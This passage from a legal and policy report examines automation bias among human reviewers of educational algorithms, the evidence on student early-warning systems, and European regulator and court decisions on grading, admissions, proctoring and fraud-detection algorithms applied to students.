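Admissions officers seem to be similarly independent. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. They trained two models of similar accuracy to score applications from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the officer saw beside each application. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's probability of admission, even where the models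 disagreed substantially.

This is reassuring for applicants, because a different but equally good model would not have changed their results. It does not show that the officers corrected errors, since admissions decisions have no right answer to compare with. The officers may have paid the score little attention, in which case the university would again have to explain why it computes one.

A university that needs evidence about its reviewers under the GDPR could use the same method outside admissions. It would train two equally accurate versions of its placement model and, where they disagreed, choose at random which recommendation the adviser saw. Suppose the versions disagreed about 20 students a year. If advisers chose the foundation level for nine of the ten students for whom it was recommended, and for two of the other ten, they would clearly be relying heavily on the software. Reliably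 detecting a weaker influence, such as 60% against 40%, would take about 190 students on whom the versions disagreed, so the university would have to pool several courses or years.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance on AI in education. In an online experiment, experienced tutors and paid online participants made a series of tutoring decisions. Some saw no suggestion, some saw an AI suggestion alone, and some saw one with highlighted text or written reasoning. When a suggestion shown alone was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5% of the time.

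Some of those people would have made the mistake anyway, but participants who saw no suggestion were wrong significantly less often on the same questions, and explanations did not remove the difference. The tutors' advantage over the online participants also disappeared when the suggestion came with written reasoning alone. The laws treat explanation and human review as safeguards that support each other, but here an explanation did not make the reviewers reliable.

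The experiment and the field studies are compatible. The advisers at Georgia State met their students repeatedly and could learn things that were not in the software's data. People who judge an isolated case on a screen have little other information to weigh against the suggestion. An adviser who places 100 students in an afternoon without meeting them is closer to the situation in the experiment.

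### Evidence from courts, child protection and other fields

There is more research outside education, but its findings are no more consistent. Much of it concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The report adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

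Lee and colleagues review studies from real institutions, which give reasons for both hope and concern:

- De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.
- Cheng and colleagues studied staff who screened similar calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation from 20%, under the algorithm alone, to 9%.
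- Albright found the opposite in Kentucky's bail courts, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.
- Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.
- Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which giving judges a risk assessment had little effect on their decisions.

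These results come from the United States or from experiments, and a hotline worker who decides whether to investigate a family has a different job from a tutor, but some of the mechanisms probably carry over. The finding about effort supports making advisers give reasons even when they agree with a recommendation, as in the placement model's oversight instructions. Albright's finding suggests that a university should compare both the model's errors and advisers' overrides between groups of students, because an adviser who moves confident students out of the foundation level and leaves quiet ones there adds a bias that testing the model would not find.

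### Can human oversight make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and compared them with research on how people perform the task. In his view, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to the person in charge, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage these tools cause.

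He proposes institutional oversight instead of relying on the individual reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

Later studies weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Advisers at Georgia State evidently used their own knowledge, and the admissions officers did not let an arbitrary score determine their decisions. But neither study shows that reviewers reliably find wrong scores, which is what oversight rules are meant to ensure. *AI Knows Best?* provides some evidence from education for Green's view, since even experienced tutors did worse with a wrong suggestion than without one.

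European law also relies on reviewers less than his argument implies. Under the AI Act, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will decide, and it must test the system's accuracy whoever uses it. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it. His objection applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits certain solely automated decisions. Real human involvement takes a decision outside that prohibition and removes the student's clearest right to an explanation, so an institution has a strong incentive to describe its staff as reviewers.

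The two laws contain part of what Green wants. A DPIA should describe the human involvement, and a FRIA must do so. Neither law expressly requires evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes, and neither gives the public a vote. A university could adopt the first half of his proposal on its own. Before the system goes live, it could give its advisers past cases with known errors, such as missing extensions, and count how many they catch.

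### Do early-warning systems help students?

An early-warning system that does not help anyone is difficult to justify under the GDPR, however well the university explains it. The largest study of long-term effects concerns the Dropout Early Warning System in the US state of Wisconsin, which used more than 40 pieces of information to estimate whether each pupil would graduate on time and sorted pupils into three risk categories. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils who had both a score from the year before high school and a known result.

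Nearly 97% of the pupils predicted to be at low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. Schools could then give priority to the high-risk group.

To find out whether this helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above and just below the system's cut-offs. These pupils were almost identical except for their category, so a jump in graduation rates at a cut-off would show the effect of the label and whatever followed from it.

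| Change of category | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

An effect of about 5 points would be large, roughly the difference between a school somewhat below the middle of the state's ranking and a very good one. But the intervals include zero, so the system may have had no effect. The method also does not measure the effect on pupils far from a cut-off, including those at the greatest risk.

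One possible reason for the weak result is that labeling a student does not in itself provide help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin did not prescribe what schools should do with the scores or systematically record what they did. So nobody can tell whether the support failed or never took place.

Perdomo and colleagues go further, arguing that directing resources to schools on the basis of district and school data would have raised graduation rates at least as much, without any individual score. Among students at the same Wisconsin school, individual data such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation, while the school and its district were strong predictors. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023), an American news organisation, that directing resources to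 schools was also "much more actionable". He and his colleagues repeated the argument in the version they published at a conference in June 2025. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction had already withdrawn the scores in October 2023 to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs.

Early-warning systems have had modest effects in randomised school trials. Perdomo and colleagues report that in a trial by Faria and colleagues (2017), with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, the systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not affect suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems also reduced course failure in the same trial. Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions with 41 schools over two years.

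The Georgia State trial is the strongest evidence in favour. After four years, the students who received intensive advising had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the others and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. The programme combined the early-warning system with regular reviews of each student's degree plan and specially trained advisers, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the advisers. Eleven institutions tried the same programme, and only Georgia State found significant benefits. The randomised trial that Susnjak and colleagues cite also tested a prediction together with an offer of help.

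A university's proportionality argument therefore has to include the support that flagged students will receive. In Wisconsin the predictions worked but the support may have been missing, so a DPIA that describes the model's accuracy and mentions only that tutors "may follow up" is incomplete. The likely gain for a single course is also modest. If the larger Wisconsin estimate applied to the example model, calling 40 flagged students would lead to about two more passes a year, with a confidence interval from one fewer to five more. A single course of 300 students could not measure an effect that small, but several courses together could, for instance by randomly choosing which flagged students tutors call first when they cannot call everyone in the same week.

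Wisconsin's alternative to individual scores does not transfer easily either. It worked because the state's schools differ so much from each other, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their results to places with a different social make-up. A university could use the approach to choose which courses need more tutorials. But all 300 students in one course share the same environment, so the simpler alternative to test there is still a rule about individual students, like the one in the DPIA.

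## How have regulators and courts treated algorithms used on students?

Regulators have mostly acted against algorithms used on students because the institution had no valid legal basis or because the system treated students unfairly. The best-known cases concern calculated grades, admission criteria, monitoring software and fraud checks. None was decided on the GDPR's right to an explanation. None involved an early-warning model, so lawyers can apply them to a tutor's dashboard only by analogy.

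### Grades based on a school's past results

In spring 2020, the International Baccalaureate Organisation (IBO), which offers its school-leaving programme in about 150 countries, cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and a factor based on each school's earlier results. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IBO declined to publish the model and denied that it was an algorithm. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, asked the IBO to confirm that it complied with seven aspects of the GDPR.

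In August 2020 Datatilsynet notified the IBO that it intended to order a correction of the grades. *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the objection was to grades based on "school context" and "historical data". A grade should record what one student achieved, so a grade that partly records what former pupils achieved is inaccurate personal data. The University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR* reports that Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, called the result unfair to hard-working students.

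The IBO had until 21 August to respond to the draft notification. By 17 August it had adjusted its results and promised that nobody would get a lower grade than before, according to *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs. A draft notification carries less weight than a final order or a judgment.

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a similar method that summer for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places there. Teachers ranked their students in each subject. The model then assigned grades in rank order so that each school's results resembled those of the previous three years, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in a subject, its best student was unlikely to get it.

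The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes. The government dropped the model four days after publishing the results, before any court could rule on it. Each student then kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

Ofqual argued that the grades were not automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, pointed out that the processing had to be fair either way. The ICO's point is more useful for early-warning models, since most of them also fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

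The objection would apply to the example model if its developer added a fourth input that raised z by 0.5 for students from schools whose former pupils often failed. Two students might each have five active days, two missed assignments and a grade one point below average, but the one from an ordinary school would score 0.59 and the one from the weaker school 0.70, so the university would flag only the second. That difference does little harm if a flag leads to a telephone call, and it may direct help where it is needed, but if a flag leads to a slower programme, the student loses a semester because of former pupils' results.

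### Disclosure of admission criteria in France

Students in France apply for undergraduate courses through a national platform, Parcoursup. Teachers' commissions at each institution review the applications for their own programme, and some use an algorithm to help. French law normally requires public bodies to give people, on request, the rules of an algorithm that contributed to an administrative decision about them, and to publish the main rules online. A 2018 act exempted the Parcoursup commissions from both duties, and the student union UNEF challenged the exemption.

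The outcome is in the Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020). The Council tested the exemption against the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789, which entitles society to hold public officials to account, and did not apply the GDPR. It accepted that the legislature could protect the secrecy of the teachers' deliberations, for several reasons:

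- The use of an algorithm is optional, and no decision may rest on one exclusively.
- Applicants can see the expected knowledge and skills and the general criteria before they apply.
- Refused applicants can ask for the criteria, their weighting and the teaching reasons for the decision.

But students' unions, journalists and researchers would never have learned which criteria the commissions had actually used, and the Council considered that disproportionate. It upheld the exemption on condition that each institution publish a report after the procedure ends, stating its criteria and how far it used an algorithm. The government promised methodological documents and training to help institutions write these reports, according to an answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

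The Council based its finding that the procedure "is not fully automated" on what the law requires of the commissions. It did not examine how much time the commissions spend on a file or how often they depart from the algorithm's ranking. Under the GDPR, a formal requirement of human review would not be enough, as a court in Amsterdam held in a case against Uber.

The publication duty goes further than European law in one respect, because it gives the public a general view of the system. Only the person concerned can use Article 15 of the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act, and neither gives that person such a view. A comparable report on the example placement model would list its three inputs and the cut-off of 0.6, and show that the panel rejected 11 of 40 recommendations. Anyone could then ask why the university uses active days. The French ruling covers only the national admission procedure,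 so publishing such a report on placement would be voluntary for a university.

### Attendance checks and exam monitoring

#### Facial recognition in a Swedish school

A secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, took attendance for three weeks by filming 22 pupils as they entered their classroom and comparing the images with registered photographs. *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the decision on the case by the Swedish data protection authority Datainspektionen (now IMY), records the school board's argument that taking attendance by hand took ten minutes a lesson and that the cameras would save 17,280 hours a year. Parents had given explicit consent, pupils could opt out, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cupboard.

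The authority still found the trial unlawful. Pupils depend on their school for grades, student finance and access to further study, so their consent was not freely given. Schools do have a public task of recording attendance, but no law expressly allowed them to use biometric data for it. The method was also disproportionate because a school can take attendance in less intrusive ways. In its risk assessment, the board concluded that the data needed no special assessment and did not cover the risks to pupils' rights.

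The board argued that this was a trial, but the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects. The authority fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) and warned it against continuing. It treated the short duration and small number of pupils as mitigating factors, but held the aim of saving time against the board as evidence that the processing was intentional. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine in June 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

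#### The Bocconi case

Bocconi, a private university in Milan, monitored remote exams during the pandemic with software from the American company Respondus. *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*, by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo, is the fullest account in English. The software blocked other web pages and photographed the student and an identity document. It analysed the video, keystrokes and response times, flagged possible misconduct and suggested which recordings to review first. A professor decided whether anything improper had happened.

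After a student complained, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the university €200,000 in September 2021. It also prohibited the university from continuing to use the students' biometric data, profile them or transfer the data to the United States. The violations included giving vague information about retention periods and transfers, processing excessive data and carrying out an inadequate data protection impact assessment.

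The Garante's ruling on the flags matters most for learning analytics. It classed them as profiling because the software evaluated students' behaviour and reliability by partly automated means, even though the professor made the final decision. It rejected consent as the legal basis because students who refused had to take the exam in person during a pandemic. The university therefore had to rely on a public task, for which the Garante required a legal provision that permitted and governed the profiling. No such provision existed, so the flags were unlawful even apart from the biometric data.

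The case spent years in the courts. Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione, held in *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024) that monitoring software can process biometric data even if a person checks its result afterwards. A Milan court confirmed the Garante's position again in November 2025.

#### The eCampus decision

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) cites both rulings. It concerns eCampus, an online university with almost 50,000 students. National accreditation guidelines required the university to verify attendance at its live lessons for trainee teachers, which had 400 to 500 participants each. At first, students confirmed their presence by responding to a pop-up. In spring 2024 the university switched to facial recognition, comparing a webcam photograph taken during the lesson with one from registration.

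Students who refused consent could not attend. The university argued that they could take the same qualification elsewhere, in person. The Garante replied that consent is not free if the alternative depends on what another organisation offers. The accreditation guidelines were not a sufficient basis either, because they lacked the necessary legal rank and content and did not mention biometrics.

The university had originally judged that there was no high risk and had not written a DPIA. During the investigation it sent the Garante a spreadsheet without a reliable date or a signature. The Garante refused to accept this as proof that the university had done an assessment before the system ended in November 2024. The Garante fined the university €50,000, out of a possible €20 million. The university had no previous violations, had cooperated and had stopped using the system on its own initiative.

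The Garante also held that state and private universities pursue the same public interest, so both must use a legal obligation or a public task as their legal basis. An Italian private university therefore cannot rely on legitimate interests to score students on its degree courses, although the GDPR's text might seem to allow this.

#### Monitoring that authorities accepted

Other authorities and courts have accepted exam monitoring. Denmark's data protection authority found the IT University of Copenhagen's use of ProctorExam for written home exams in spring 2020 lawful (Rosengaard, 2021, *The Danish Data Protection Agency*). The University of Amsterdam decided in May 2020 to use Proctorio only for exams without a suitable alternative, according to the ruling annotated by Eskens (2021). Dutch courts rejected the student representatives' challenge at first instance and on appeal.

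The difference probably comes partly from the systems and partly from national law. The Garante classed the Respondus analysis as biometric, so the strict rules on sensitive data applied, and Italian law required a specific legal provision. The University of Amsterdam had limited its use of monitoring software in advance, so it could show why each monitored exam needed it.

### Discrimination

#### Proctorio and a student in Amsterdam

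Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, had trouble getting into her online exams and sometimes lost access to them. The university used Proctorio, which checks for a face in front of the webcam. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the error messages included "face not found" and "room too dark". The university denied discrimination and blamed an unstable internet connection, and the supplier cited an external investigation that had found nothing wrong.

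Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 the Institute found that she had presented enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. Privacy-Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* describes this as the first time anyone had substantiated a suspicion of algorithmic discrimination before the Institute.

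Ten months later, the Institute concluded in a non-binding ruling that the software had not discriminated against her, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). It did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had relied on the supplier's information under the pressure of the pandemic. But it found that the university had racially discriminated against her by taking seven months to deal with her complaint. The university apologised and said that it would review its complaints procedures, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

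The procedure matters more than the result. Pocornie's own experience and general evidence about such software were enough to oblige the university to respond with data, and she did not have to know how the face detection worked. A university that keeps no logs and has never compared error rates would have little to respond with. The leniency about testing also depended on an emergency, and a university that buys software today has time to ask for results by group.

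#### DUO's fraud checks

The case closest to an early-warning model concerns DUO, the Dutch agency that administers student finance. Students who lived away from their parents received a higher grant, and some claimed it falsely. For about ten years DUO used an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate, often by visiting the student's address. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents.

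DUO's criteria did not include ethnicity, but investigators checked students with a migration background more often because these students are more likely to attend vocational education and to live near their parents. After journalists reported the pattern in 2023, DUO stopped using the algorithm, and an external investigation found indirect discrimination. The minister apologised in March 2024. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no proper justification for its criteria, so the processing was discriminatory and therefore unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students for fines and reclaimed grants.

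Invented numbers can illustrate the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 vocational students and 1,000 university students, and 5% of each group make false claims. If an agency visits 400 of the vocational students and 100 of the university students, it will find about 20 false claims in the first group and 5 in the second. It will also visit about 380 honest vocational students but only about 95 honest university students. Its records will then make it look as if vocational students cheat more, although the rates are identical.

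DUO's staff had chosen the criteria themselves, so the algorithm, like the example model, would probably not count as an AI system under the AI Act. Equality law and the GDPR still applied, and they led to by far the largest payment in any of these cases.

In 2024 the Garante also asked INVALSI, Italy's national testing institute, for information on its possible plan to add test results to the digital record attached to school-leaving diplomas, according to Mancarella (2024) in *Amministrazione digitale e privacy*. The inquiry concerned the legal basis for sharing test results, not INVALSI's "fragility" indicator.

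### Why the right to an explanation decided so little

In the monitoring cases, an explanation would not have made the institution's conduct lawful. Even if Bocconi had told every student exactly why the software flagged them, it would still have had no legal basis for the flags. Authorities can also demand documents under their own powers, without relying on the student's right of access. Another reason is that almost all of these systems were in use before the Court of Justice confirmed the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

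*Mercificazione e sorveglianza*, a lecture by the Italian law professor Caso (2023), lists transparency among the issues in the Bocconi decision, including transparency about the algorithm's logic. In France, transparency was the main issue, but the right to it came from the constitution and belonged to the public.

Information also helps students notice that something is wrong. Pocornie could suspect the face detection because the error message mentioned her face. The students whom DUO investigated saw an inspector at the door and had no reason to suspect a risk score. Even a full explanation of one student's score would not have revealed the pattern across students, which journalists found by putting the cases together.

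Systems that students cannot see are probably less likely to reach an authority. Students notice a camera, a refused place or an unexpected grade. They do not see a tutor's dashboard unless the university mentions it, and a student who never gets a call has no visible reason to complain. The Swedish authority learned of the attendance trial from the media, and a student's complaint started the Bocconi case. A lack of complaints about a dashboard is therefore poor evidence that it is lawful.

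### What carries over to a tutor dashboard

Some of the reasoning applies almost unchanged to the example model's dashboard, and some depends on biometric data or serious consequences for the student.

| Position of the authority or court | Case | Does it apply to the dashboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging students for staff to review is profiling | Bocconi | Yes, because a flag above 0.6 has the same function |
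| Students' consent is usually not free | Skellefteå, Bocconi, eCampus | Yes, though the university can still let students opt out |
| A pilot has to meet every requirement | Skellefteå | Yes, even for a trial with one seminar group |
| The institution must be able to prove when it wrote the DPIA | eCampus | Yes, so it should date and sign the document |
| Biometric data need a specific law | Skellefteå, eCampus | No, because the model uses none |
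| A student's result must not depend on former pupils | IBO | Mainly if the score affects grades or placement |
| Neutral criteria can discriminate | DUO | Yes, but an offer of help does less harm than a fraud check |

The hardest question is still whether a general duty to teach and support students is a sufficient legal basis for profiling them. Under the Garante's reasoning in the Bocconi case, an Italian university would need a legal provision that permits and governs the profiling, so a dashboard that rests only on the university's general mission would be unlawful, however helpful. Italy relaxed its rules soon after that decision, and public administrations may now process ordinary personal data where necessary for a public task. An Italian public university therefore has a better argument today than Bocconi had, at least for non-sensitive data.

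The Swedish decision suggests a more workable test. Ordinary attendance records need no special law, but the more intrusive the processing is, the more precise and predictable the law must be. Under Swedish constitutional law, a significant intrusion that amounts to surveillance or mapping of someone's personal circumstances needs express legal support. A weekly count of active days and missed assignments is close to an attendance register, but a system that combines hundreds of indicators, including late tuition payments, is much closer to such mapping. A university in Sweden would be unwise to justify such a system by a general duty to support students.
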